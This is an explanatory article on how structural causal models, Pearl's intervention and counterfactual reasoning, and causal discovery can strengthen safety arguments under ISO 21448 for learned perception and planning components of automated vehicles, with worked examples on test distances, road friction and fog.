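# Structural causal models in safety arguments for learned components of automated vehicles

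## What a safety argument must show, and what a causal model is

An automated vehicle drives without a human at the controls, so it has to detect the lanes, vehicles and people around it, predict where the vehicles and people will go, and choose a path. Learned components, such as an object detector or a planner, do much of this work. Their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Before the vehicle goes into service, its developer has to argue that the whole system is acceptably safe. Some safety researchers propose strengthening that argument with a structural causal model, a mathematical description of how conditions such as fog or a slippery road cause perception errors, bad decisions and collisions.

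A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its main claim is broad, for instance that a motorway pilot injures no more people per kilometre than human drivers do on the same roads. Narrower claims support it (the vehicle detects stationary cars in time, it slows down on wet roads), and test reports, analyses and fleet records support those. For an automated vehicle, the stated use is its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. A claim that holds on a dry motorway may well fail on an icy one, so the developer has to define the ODD before arguing for any claim.

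An argument that a system is acceptably safe needs a number, or at least a rule, for how much risk is acceptable. Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but these definitions do not specify how much risk is unreasonable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ways to set the limit, such as promising that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as good as a comparable system already in use. It also works through an example from the standards, in which an automatic emergency brake sometimes brakes when it shouldn't. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year, which gives the average distance between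 collisions, and requires the brake's false alarms to be at least that far apart.

### From a weakness in the system to harm

ISO 26262, the older of the two main automotive safety standards, deals with malfunctions such as a broken wire, a processor fault, or code that departs from its specification. A camera-based detector can miss a pedestrian against a low sun without any such malfunction. ISO 21448, released in June 2022, covers these cases under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that performs inadequately without malfunctioning. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a study of errors in AI-enabled driving, ISO 26262 does not yet sufficiently cover the weaknesses of AI components, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them in its scope.

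ISO 21448 traces harm back along a chain that starts with a functional insufficiency, a weakness present in the system from the design stage. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these weaknesses into incomplete requirements, where nobody specified the right behaviour, and technical limitations, where the system cannot deliver it. The weakness has no effect until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, which is a condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) gives fog, glare, twilight and potholes as candidates. The hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, which becomes a hazardous event in certain surroundings. If nobody controls that event, it leads to harm.

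Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, illustrate the chain with a truck that has plates of ice on its roof. The sensors of the automated vehicle behind it can observe the truck's load only in part, which is a technical limitation, so the vehicle does not drop back. This omission counts as hazardous behaviour, just as a wrong action would. When the ice begins to fall, the vehicle may still avoid the ice by emergency braking; otherwise the plates hit it and may injure its passengers. The ice can also start a different chain. If the developer specified a poor evasive manoeuvre, the falling plates are the triggering condition, the swerve is the hazardous behaviour, and the people at risk include those in the next lane.

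Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 uses "hazardous behaviour" throughout and bases its definitions of hazard and triggering condition on it, but never defines the term. Defining it by its causes or consequences would be circular. They instead define a hazard simply as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. These definitions matter because a developer who wants to assign a probability to each link must know which event that probability refers to.

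ISO 21448 requires developers to search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, test the known hazardous scenarios, show that the risk from unknown ones is also low enough, and keep monitoring the fleet after release. Putze and colleagues note that its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy all permit a purely qualitative evaluation, although its examples rely heavily on quantitative criteria. The standard still carries legal weight. UN Regulation No. 157, on the approval of automated lane keeping systems, requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and a German ordinance accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

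Two newer documents add guidance on topics that ISO 21448 covers only briefly, though neither resolves the difficulty discussed next. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) concerns artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for an AI component, the quality and completeness of its data, architectural measures that limit the effects of its errors, and the evidence needed for its assurance argument. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system.

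### A component without a full specification

In engineering, verifying a product means checking it against its specification. Engineers can write a nearly complete specification for a brake controller, giving the pressure to apply at each pedal force and wheel speed. Nobody can write the equivalent for a pedestrian detector, because it would have to state whether each possible grid of pixel values shows a pedestrian. Engineers train a network because they cannot write that rule themselves. They can require the detector to "detect pedestrians on the road" and refine this by distance, size and how much of the body is visible, but they will still fail to foresee some cases, such as a person in a wheelchair or someone carrying a mattress.

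The training examples fill the gap only implicitly. A thousand labelled images of pedestrians at dusk are not a requirement about dusk that a tester could check. A network's output can also change sharply with small changes in its input, so a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one. Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what society expects of the function and what the written requirements express. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a causal model of the vehicle's surroundings and internal state as a way to close this gap. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) also recommends causal models of the environment and the system, arguing that they permit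 more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

A causal model of weather and traffic might make explicit the conditions under which the detector has to work and how those conditions depend on one another, so that a reviewer can at least see which ones the requirements leave out. It will not define what counts as a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

### How far test driving can go

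If nobody can verify the detector against a specification, an obvious alternative is to drive the vehicle and count collisions. The arithmetic of this is simple. Suppose a developer wants to show that its vehicle travels at least 3.85 million km, on average, between collisions. The limit is then a collision rate of p = 1/3,850,000 per kilometre. Assume that collisions occur independently and at a constant rate. A vehicle exactly at the limit gets through n kilometres without a collision with probability

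(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

and a worse vehicle with a smaller probability still. For 95% confidence, the developer makes n large enough that a vehicle at the limit or worse would pass no more than 5% of the time. That means e^(−np) ≤ 0.05, so np must be at least −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Rounded, n ≈ 3/p. Three times 3.85 million km comes to about 11.6 million km, every one of them free of collisions.

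Betschinske and colleagues derive the same rule from an annex of ISO 21448. Under their rule, a vehicle fails if it has one collision before the end of the test. Depending on how severe the collision was, the developer must then modify the system and begin a new test. The developer may not simply keep driving, because extending a failed test gives an unsafe vehicle extra chances to pass. The developer can decide at the outset to tolerate one collision, but under the same assumptions the distance then rises to about 4.74/p, or 18.3 million km. The 3/p figure is also optimistic because a vehicle that exactly meets the target would pass the collision-free test only one time in twenty. Even a vehicle ten times better than the target would fail it about one time in four.

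Driving 11.6 million km is a discouraging prospect for a carmaker with a handful of prototypes, but a big robotaxi operator can do it in months. By Waymo's own count, its cars drove about 20.9 million miles in Phoenix alone in 2024. However, an operator can accumulate that distance only after deploying its vehicles, and the safety case has to exist before then. Rarer harms also require far more driving. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, and applying the same rule to that rate gives a requirement of about 250 million miles without a death.

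The rule's assumptions are a bigger problem than the distance it requires. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Strigini defended the conclusion of the RAND researcher Nidhi Kalra and colleagues that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone. He stressed that inferring safety from distance driven assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A software update violates that assumption. If the developer retrains the detector after 8 million clean kilometres, those kilometres were driven with the old detector, and how far they count as evidence for the new one depends on an argument that the change made nothing worse. Moving to another city or season raises the same doubt, since a clean record in Phoenix includes very little driving in snow.

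Researchers have looked for ways to get by with less driving. Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, extrapolate from near-collisions, which are much more common than collisions, and find that the result depends significantly on how one measures nearness. Another route is to split the rate of hazardous behaviour into factors:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the triggering condition × probability of the behaviour given the condition.

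Weather records can supply the first factor, how often fog occurs, and trials in fog can supply the second, how often failures occur in it, so testers don't have to wait for the two to coincide on public roads. The standard applies the same idea to the step from failure to collision. If only one false braking in a hundred leads to a collision, the tolerable rate of false braking is a hundred times the tolerable rate of collisions, and the required test distance shrinks by the same factor. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten such approaches and concluded that all have substantial shortcomings and none can fully replace driving on real roads.

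The weak point of the factoring is dependence. Putze and colleagues criticise the standard's own example for assuming a single path to harm and for treating the factors as if they had nothing to do with the system under test. They propose to add up all the paths. For every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that can lead to a harm H,

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T).

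Every factor may depend on the vehicle. A vehicle that prefers motorways meets more trucks, so its route planning changes its exposure to falling ice. A developer who wants to reuse a factor measured on an earlier vehicle, or in another country, needs a reason to think it still applies, and the conditional probability alone does not provide one. Neurohr raises a related objection to the chain itself, which is a linear sequence of events that suits expert discussion but causes problems when evaluated with probability theory. In the slides, Neurohr then calls for a more formal framework of causality, and the candidate is the one developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

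### Variables, equations and a graph

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables, an equation giving each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, brought this apparatus to the analysis of dangerous traffic situations. In general form each equation reads

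Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes, or parents, of Vᵢ, and uᵢ for everything else that affects it.

A small model of braking needs four variables: rain R, road friction F, the vehicle's speed V and its braking distance D.

R = U_R
F = f_F(R, U_F)
V = f_V(R, U_V)
D = V² / (2gF) + U_D

Rain lowers friction, by an amount that also depends on the tyres and the road surface (U_F). It also makes drivers, human or automated, slow down, some more than others (U_V). The last equation is the textbook formula for the braking distance of a vehicle braking as hard as friction permits, with g for gravitational acceleration and U_D for slopes and delays in the brakes. Each equals sign works in one direction only, so a change in friction changes the braking distance, but a change in braking distance does not change the friction.

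The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no cycles. Here the arrows are R → F, R → V, F → D and V → D. An arrow is a weak assumption because it only allows for a direct influence. Koopmann and colleagues stress that the information is in the missing arrows. This graph has no arrow from F to V, so it assumes that drivers respond to rain and never to the grip of the road itself. That assumption is false for a driver who feels the wheels slip, which makes it a good place for a critic of the model to start.

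A full causal model in Pearl's sense also requires the noise terms to be independent of one another. Each variable is then independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given its parents. This property is called the Markov condition. In the example, once the friction and the speed are known, knowing that it rained gives no more information about the braking distance. If it does, perhaps because wet brake discs respond late, the modeller has overlooked a cause.

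### Seeing and doing

Suppose a fleet's records show that slower vehicles have long braking distances for their speed. Vehicles in the records are often slow because it is raining, and rain also makes the road slippery. A reader who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that driving slowly does little good. Observing that a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h provides evidence about the weather, but setting its speed to 50 km/h, for instance with a software limit, does not change the weather.

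Pearl's notation keeps the two apart. P(D | V = 50) is the distribution of braking distances among vehicles that someone observes at 50 km/h. P(D | do(V = 50)) is the distribution that would result if someone set the speed of all vehicles to 50 km/h. This setting from outside is an intervention. In the model one carries it out by deleting the equation for V, writing V = 50 in its place and leaving the other equations alone; in the graph, one cuts the arrow from R into V. The probabilities change accordingly. Before the intervention the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable,

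P(r) · P(f | r) · P(v | r) · P(d | f, v),

and the intervention removes the factor P(v | r) and fixes v at 50 in the last one.

Rain is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even where neither affects the other. Medical researchers deal with confounders by assigning treatments at random, so that no other factor affects who receives them. Koopmann and colleagues explain why road safety researchers can seldom do the same. Researchers may not create black ice on a public road for an experiment, other road users have not consented to take part in a trial, and results from a simulator or a proving ground apply to the road only if interventions have the same effects in both settings.

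Observational data can sometimes take the place of the experiment. If a set of measured variables S accounts for all the confounding between X and Y, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) · P(s).

For the braking example, this means comparing fast and slow vehicles separately in rain and in dry weather, then averaging the results by how often it rains. Ordinary conditioning, P(y | x) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) · P(s | x), differs only in its weights. Rain is overrepresented among slow vehicles, so P(s | x) gives it too much weight for them, whereas P(s) is the share of rainy driving overall. Averaging with P(s) requires records of both fast and slow driving in every kind of weather included, a requirement called positivity.

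### Which variables to adjust for

An adjustment set is a set of variables whose measurement allows this computation. Adjusting for every variable that can be measured can lead to two mistakes, the second harder to spot than the first. The first is adjusting for a consequence of X, which may remove part of the effect under study. For example, a safety engineer who wants to know how speed affects injuries, but compares only crashes with the same force of impact, has removed most of the effect of speed.

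A graph of five variables in Neurohr's slides shows that adjusting for a confounder can still leave a biased estimate. The variables have driving names here for illustration. The hour of the day (V₁) and a football match nearby (V₂) both influence traffic density (V₃). Hour and density influence the vehicle's speed (X), the hour through a speed limit that applies only at certain times. Match, density and speed all influence whether the vehicle has to brake hard (Y), the match because supporters step into the road. Density is a confounder because it influences both speed and braking, but adjusting for it alone gives a biased estimate of the effect of speed on hard braking. Density is also a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Hour and match are unrelated overall, but they become related among records with heavy traffic, because if the road is full at an hour when it is normally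 empty, there is probably a match on. The hour affects speed and the match affects braking, so this relation creates a spurious link between X and Y. The valid adjustment sets in this graph are hour and density, match and density, or all three.

Pearl's back-door criterion turns such reasoning into a rule. A set S is valid if it meets two conditions:

- No member of S is a descendant of X, that is, a direct or indirect effect of it.
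- S blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X.

A path is blocked if it contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. Software can apply this rule to graphs too large to check by eye, and Koopmann and colleagues use one such program, pgmpy. But no program can determine whether the graph is correct. If the modeller forgot a common cause, the formula still produces a number, and a reader can't detect the omission from that number.

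### Questions about what would have happened

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, follow Pearl in arranging causal questions as a ladder with three steps. Association concerns what we can infer from one observation about another, such as how often vehicles travelling at 50 km/h stop in time. Intervention concerns what happens to a whole population under a change, such as how often the vehicles would stop in time if a limiter held them all to 50 km/h. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different, such as whether a vehicle that hit a cyclist at 70 km/h on a wet day would have stopped in time at 50 km/h.

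Investigators can use an SCM to answer such a question in three steps. First, they work out the noise terms of the case from the record of the crash. If they know the speed, the friction and the distance the vehicle needed to stop, they can get U_D from the last braking equation by subtraction. Second, they replace the equation for speed with V = 50. Third, they compute the braking distance again, using the friction and U_D from the crash. The result applies to that road, those tyres and those brakes, whereas the result of an intervention is an average over all the conditions that could have occurred.

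A causal Bayesian network has the same kind of graph but no equations. For each variable, it holds a table or distribution of that variable's probabilities given its direct causes. These probabilities are enough to compute the effects of interventions, because the method of deleting a factor uses nothing else. They are generally not enough for counterfactuals, because different mechanisms can produce identical tables. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians twice as often in glare as in ordinary light. In glare, it might miss everyone it would miss in ordinary light, plus as many again. Or it might miss entirely different people in the two conditions, such as those in dark coats in ordinary light and those in pale coats in glare. Both mechanisms produce the same table, but they give different answers when an investigator asks whether the detector would have seen a pedestrian it missed in glare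 if there had been no glare. The probability that it would have is one half under the first mechanism and one under the second.

Much of the published automotive work uses Bayesian networks of some kind, but papers differ in what they call causal. Two studies of lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, show the range of uses. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* has an expert draw the causal relations among known triggering conditions, and according to the study's summary (2023), causal inference is then performed on the result. Adee (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, looks for unknown conditions. A statistical test picks out the relevant scenes, experts examine them for a possible cause, and the cause is added to the network for another test. In their review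 of the literature, Gansch and colleagues classify both studies as using causal arrows but addressing only correlational questions. They do compute interventions with their own network. Koopmann and colleagues define their models with structural equations in the full sense, but their formulas for causal effects need only the graph and the measured data, so the equations can stay unspecified.

This simplification is reasonable for most questions in a safety analysis. To estimate how much fog raises the rate of missed pedestrians, a developer needs to reason about interventions but not counterfactuals, and filling in a table from data is much easier than justifying an equation. Equations are needed for claims about single events, such as the claim that a particular crash would not have happened with the new software. Zou and colleagues do build on full SCMs, combining the causal dependencies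 with symbolic constraints and probabilities. They demonstrate the method on hazard analysis and the derivation of safety requirements for automated driving.

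## Building a causal graph of the driving environment

A causal graph for a safety argument usually starts from a suspicion, for instance that slippery roads make automated driving more dangerous. Koopmann and colleagues describe how to turn such a suspicion into a graph as part of a larger "criticality analysis", a search for the factors in traffic that raise the combined risk to everyone in a situation. They call these factors criticality phenomena. Before drawing any arrows, the analyst checks that the phenomenon is observable, that danger rises when it is present, and that no existing graph explains it. For example, a graph for slick road surfaces might make a separate one for low friction unnecessary.

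### Threshold, metric and context

An intervention sets a variable to a value, and a phenomenon such as heavy rain is one value of the variable rain. The analyst therefore defines a variable with two values, phenomenon present and phenomenon absent, and chooses the threshold between them. Conventional thresholds differ; for heavy rain, the American Meteorological Society uses 7.6 mm in an hour and Germany's weather service uses 10 mm. If the analyst sets the threshold far too low, drizzle counts as heavy rain, and a real effect can vanish from the results because most drizzle does little harm.

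The next step is to choose a criticality metric, a number that measures how dangerous a traffic situation is. In the graph, arrows lead into the metric and none lead out. The metric has to suit the phenomenon being studied. Koopmann and colleagues suggest braking distance as a simple candidate for heavy rain, but it would be useless for glare, which delays the start of braking without lengthening the braking distance.

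The analyst also writes down the context, a set of statements about what exists in the scene and what limits apply to it. These statements use terms from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things found on and around roads and their properties. Without a context, a graph for heavy rain would have to cover every scene where heavy rain can fall, from a car park to a motorway junction. Each added restriction makes the graph simpler, but its results then apply to fewer situations.

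After making these choices, the analyst adds the phenomenon and the metric to the graph, then the causes of the phenomenon and the variables through which it affects the metric. Every variable must have a range of values and, if it is a quantity, a unit. "Bad road surface" has neither, so the analyst might replace it with the thickness of the water film in metres, the percentage of the road covered with ice, and a measure of roughness. If the analyst can't find a range for a factor, the factor is poorly defined or at the wrong level of detail. The analyst must then refine it further or leave it in the noise term. Refinement continues at least until the graph contains no cycles.

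### A graph for slippery roads

Koopmann and colleagues apply the procedure to a reduced coefficient of friction, which they define as μ ≤ 0.4. The coefficient μ is roughly the largest horizontal force the tyres can transmit divided by the weight they carry. The context requires an automated vehicle on a curved road or at a junction, with no roadworks or other temporary changes to the road. It allows any weather but excludes other vehicles that affect the automated vehicle's behaviour, for reasons related to cycles in the causal graph.

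Fifteen published metrics met their requirements. They settled on a combination of two, the brake threat number (BTN) and the steer threat number (STN), and adapted both to a scene without other traffic:

BTN = required braking deceleration / available braking deceleration
STN = required lateral acceleration / available lateral acceleration

The required deceleration is the lowest braking limit with which the vehicle can still complete its driving task, such as stopping at a junction. The available deceleration is the lowest that the road allows anywhere along the trajectories that would complete the task. The STN is the equivalent measure for cornering. A value above 1 means the task requires more grip than is available.

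On a level road with μ = 0.4, the available acceleration in any direction is at most about 0.4 × 9.81 = 3.9 m/s². A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with 40 m in which to stop must brake at 2.4 m/s², so its BTN is 0.61. With μ = 0.8 the BTN would be 0.31, and with μ = 0.2 it would be 1.23 and the vehicle would overshoot. Taking a bend with a radius of 60 m at the same speed would require a lateral acceleration of 3.2 m/s², which gives an STN of 0.82 at μ = 0.4. Koopmann and colleagues first suggest using the larger of BTN and STN as the metric, but in their detailed example they leave open how to combine the two, because choosing a method would require calibration experiments.

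The finished graph has about forty variables. The first are the date, time and location, followed by humidity, dew point, precipitation and air temperature. Next is the state of the road, including its water film, ice, material, roughness, and any leaves or oil on it. Variables for the vehicle include its mass, its maximum braking torque, and the type, pressure and temperature of its tyres. Those for the driving task include the speed limit, the road curvature, the distance to the next stop line, and the planned steering and acceleration from the planner.

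Software then searched the graph for an adjustment set for the effect of low friction on the metric. It returned nine variables:

- the tyres' type, wet-grip rating, pressure and temperature;
- the vehicle's forward speed, the lengthwise slip of its wheels, and its slip angle (the angle between where it points and where it moves);
- the planned steering and the planned acceleration.

None of the nine variables describes the weather. Rain also slows the vehicle, but the recorded speed already accounts for that. Most of the variables come from sensors, the stability control system or the planner, so an instrumented fleet could record them. Friction is harder to record because the vehicle can only approximate it from other sensor values.

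A valid adjustment set contains no effects of the phenomenon, so this graph assumes that friction doesn't influence the planned acceleration or the speed. An estimate based on it would therefore describe a vehicle that doesn't react to the grip of the road. The graph is wrong for a planner that slows down when it senses the wheels slipping, and adjusting for the planned acceleration would hide the benefit of that reaction. A tyre's friction coefficient also depends on how much the tyre slips, while a slippery surface makes the wheels slip more. A graph without cycles can include only one of these two arrows.

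Koopmann and colleagues also work with discrete values, so speed, pressure and temperature, which are continuous, have to be divided into bins. With only three bins for each of the nine variables, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and positivity has to hold in each one that occurs. Wider bins need less data but reintroduce confounding. If a single bin covers speeds from 50 to 80 km/h, the vehicles in it on slippery roads will probably be slower than those on dry roads, and the comparison will mix the effects of friction and speed.

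The 2022 paper contains no estimates from this graph and leaves quantifying it to future work. The only effects it computes come from a toy model with assumed probabilities, in which heavy rain raises the chance of a long braking distance from 0.4 to 0.6. So far, the friction graph provides only explicit assumptions and a list of what to measure.

### Who supplies the arrows

The arrows in the friction graph come from the analysts' own understanding and from published physics. Koopmann and colleagues used existing models of how tyre temperature affects friction and of how braking and cornering share the available grip. Arrows based on such models are fairly secure because rubber behaves the same way under every make of vehicle. An arrow from the road's curvature to the planned speed is less secure because it describes one planner's behaviour, which a software update can change.

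Causal discovery methods estimate the arrows from data instead. One family builds on an idea of the economist Clive Granger. To test whether a leading car influences the car behind it, an algorithm predicts the follower's speed from the follower's own past, then again with the leader's past added. If the second prediction is significantly better, the algorithm draws an arrow from the leader to the follower. A traffic light that makes both cars brake, one shortly after the other, can produce the same improvement even if neither car influences the other. Other methods test which variables become independent once others are known, but they may be unable to determine the direction of every arrow. For example, a chain in which rain wets the road and the wet road lengthens braking distances implies the same pattern of independence as the reverse chain, so the data alone cannot show which direction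 is correct.

The Oxford paper *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (2023) benchmarked ten discovery methods on driving scenes, and Howard (2025) gives detailed results in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*. The scenes were very simple, each with one car following another and at least one vehicle that interacted with neither. Using only the vehicles' speeds or accelerations, a method had to find the link between leader and follower and report no others. Howard took scenes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and from Woven Prediction, which a fleet of automated vehicles recorded in Palo Alto, and generated more by computer. The F1 score combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method finds; a perfect score is 1.

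| Data | Scenes | Best mean F1 | Mean F1 of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 115 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Woven Prediction | 50 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Computer-generated | 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

DYNOTEARS performed best on both sets of real data. It fits a linear prediction model to all the vehicles at once and keeps the links with large weights. On highD, it found the true link in 80% of scenes, the same rate as random guessing, and on average only 12% of the links it reported were real. These figures overstate the methods' performance because each is the best result from several parameter settings. The highD test was also lenient, since a method only had to connect the right two cars, not identify which one influenced the other.

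Howard attributes the gap between real and generated scenes mainly to the sparse and inconsistent interactions in real traffic. A real scene of 30 seconds or less contains a few interactions at most, whereas each generated scene had twelve in about a minute. Human reaction times also vary, while the generated follower always reacted after half a second. Sensor noise probably contributed as well. The better scores on Woven Prediction may be partly due to the scenes Howard picked by hand, which favoured visible reactions such as braking to a stop.

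The benchmark concerns links between vehicles, so it gives little evidence of whether an algorithm could find the arrows from weather to friction or from fog to missed pedestrians. Records of those relations can cover thousands of journeys instead of half a minute, which makes the task somewhat easier, but the algorithm would still have to deal with confounding and determine which way the arrows point.

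A follow-up, *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023), instead uses simulation to consider what a driver would have done had another driver acted differently. Howard reports that one such method outperformed all ten earlier methods. But it first needs an approximate model of how drivers behave, which itself requires expert knowledge. For now, a developer has good reason to base the graph's arrows on expert knowledge and physics, and to use the data to test them.

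### From a list of conditions to a causal world model

The friction graph covers one phenomenon in one context, but a safety case has to cover everything in the ODD. Koopmann and colleagues suggest linking the graphs of different phenomena through a shared database, but leave that to future work. Zou and colleagues aim for the wider scope from the start with Structural Causal World Models. These models represent conditions in the environment, in the context of use and inside the system, and define the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. They express symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal links in a form meant to be readable by people and verifiable by machine.

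One rule shows what each ingredient could add to an ordinary ODD description. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must not drive when precipitation is at least 10 mm per hour and the temperature is 0 °C or below. Separate limits for rain and temperature would also rule out dry winter days and warm downpours, whereas a symbolic constraint can restrict only the combination. Probabilities add how likely the road is to be icy under given conditions, and how far to trust a thermometer that reads 1 °C. The causal links explain the rule: rain and frost produce ice, ice lowers friction, and low friction lengthens braking. They also reveal a gap in the rule, which permits driving on ice left by last night's rain once the rain has stopped.

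Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, contrasts the needs of assurance with the capabilities of current learned world models, which are neural networks trained to predict how a scene will develop. Such a network may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but a safety case needs the effect of changing visibility, along with the operating limits and assumptions behind that estimate. In most learned models, those limits and assumptions are not part of the model itself. Zou also points out that the perception system, planner, simulator, runtime monitor and safety case may each assume a different level of acceptable risk or a different ODD boundary.

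A shared causal model could remove such inconsistencies. Zou and colleagues intend to use theirs for hazard analysis, for checking probabilistic guarantees and for monitoring on the road. However, an arrow missing from a shared model would affect all of these activities, and the monitor could not detect what the hazard analysis had overlooked. It is also hard to say how much work a model of a complete ODD would take, or whether two teams would build the same one.

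### Time and other road users

Any model of a complete ODD has to include traffic, which the friction graph leaves out. Suppose car A is on a motorway and car B is joining from a slip road. B pulls in because A has left a gap, and A slows down because B is pulling in. A graph with one variable for each car's behaviour needs arrows in both directions, which makes a cycle. Indexing the variables by time removes the cycle, because the gap at one moment affects B's move a moment later, and that move affects A's speed later still. Koopmann and colleagues recognise this and propose time-dependent graphs as a next step. Until then, the omission of traffic is a serious limitation, since a graph without other vehicles cannot describe a rear-end collision.

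Adding time makes the graph much larger, because a full time graph repeats every variable at every time step. With forty variables over 30 seconds, at ten steps per second, it has 12,000 nodes. A window graph keeps only enough steps to span the longest delay between a cause and its effect. If that delay is 2.5 seconds, the graph needs 26 copies of each variable, or 1,040 nodes. A window graph is valid only if the same causal relations hold at every moment, a condition called causal stationarity. Traffic may violate this condition too, because the graph gains and loses arrows as vehicles enter and leave the scene.

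Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems*, propose new kinds of variable to deal with these problems. Their simplest example is speed, which equals the speed one time step earlier plus the acceleration multiplied by the length of the step. They add a previous-time-step variable instead of copying "speed" for every step, so the graph stays the same size however long the scene lasts. To evaluate this variable, the program sets the model's clock back one step, computes the speed at that time, and then resets the clock. That earlier speed depends on a still earlier one, so the program keeps stepping back until it reaches a value already stored in a buffer variable. The graph now has a loop, but every computation runs back through time and never returns to the same moment.

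A time-conditional variable takes its value from one parent before a set time and from another parent afterwards. An investigator could use it to replay a crash as recorded up to two seconds before impact, then switch to a version in which the car brakes. It can also add or remove a vehicle. Socket variables let modellers connect separate models, such as one for each car, and disconnect them later. An ordinary SCM has no mechanism for this. Howard and Kunze also prove that, with these extensions, a model can handle a changing set of road users while keeping a form of causal stationarity.

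They advise against trying to discover such models from data, and build theirs from established knowledge of mechanics, control and planning. Their driving example has modules for rigid bodies, a front-wheel-drive car, motor and steering control, and a simple planner. Because the modules contain equations, they can work with continuous speeds and forces without dividing them into bins. But someone has to write every equation, including new ones for anything an analyst wants to add, such as fog or a pedestrian detector. For the automated vehicle's planner, the analyst can in principle run the planner's own software inside the model, but for the human drivers around it, the analyst has to assume how they decide.

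## How environmental conditions cause perception errors

An analyst can use the object detector's own software as its equation in a causal model, as with the planner. Once training is finished, the detector's weights are fixed, and the same image always gives the same output. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) therefore omits the noise term from the network's equation in its causal graph of image formation. The uncertain equations are the earlier ones, which describe how fog, glare or a parked van affects the data before they reach the network.

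Because the model has separate equations for fog and for the network, a software update replaces only the network's equation. The developer can keep the fog equations, run the new network on the same foggy images, and count the objects that it misses and the planner therefore ignores.

### From the scene to the sensor data

For fog, physics supplies a good first equation. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, add fog to camera images from a driving simulator with Koschmieder's law, which gives the brightness I of each pixel as

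I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

Here J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. A lidar pulse travels out and back, so fog multiplies its returning power by e^(−2αR), where R is the range and α is the lidar counterpart of β.

The densest fog in *FogDrive* has α = 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 50 m. A car 40 m away keeps about 9% of its contrast in the camera image, while its lidar echo keeps less than 1% of its clear-air power. In the lightest fog, with a visibility of about 165 m, the car keeps 49% of its contrast and its echo keeps 24% of its power. The fog also reflects the lidar's light. If the fog's echo is stronger than the car's, the sensor reports a point in mid-air, nearer than the car.

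In fog, some information about objects is lost between the sensor and the network. A lidar usually turns each returning signal into points by looking for peaks, and according to *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset of raw lidar signals, conventional peak detection discards most object returns in dense fog. Retraining the network cannot recover the discarded returns. If the causal graph includes a variable for peak detection between fog and missed objects, instead of a single arrow, an engineer can see where to intervene.

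The causal graph needs no arrow from fog to radar data. Radar's wavelength is about 4 mm and fog droplets measure at most 0.04 mm, so the waves pass through fog almost unweakened, and Panwar and colleagues leave their radar data unchanged. They find that adding radar to camera and lidar improves detection at every fog density. This result depends partly on omitting the arrow, because fog could not degrade their radar data.

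Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, review alternatives to the simple fog equation. Some researchers give each colour its own fog density, and others add random patches of thicker fog or vary the density with height. Several older programs left distant parts of the scene clear or tinted the fog blue or green. Mohamed and Huang corrected both faults. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred their images to those of an established method 93% of the time.

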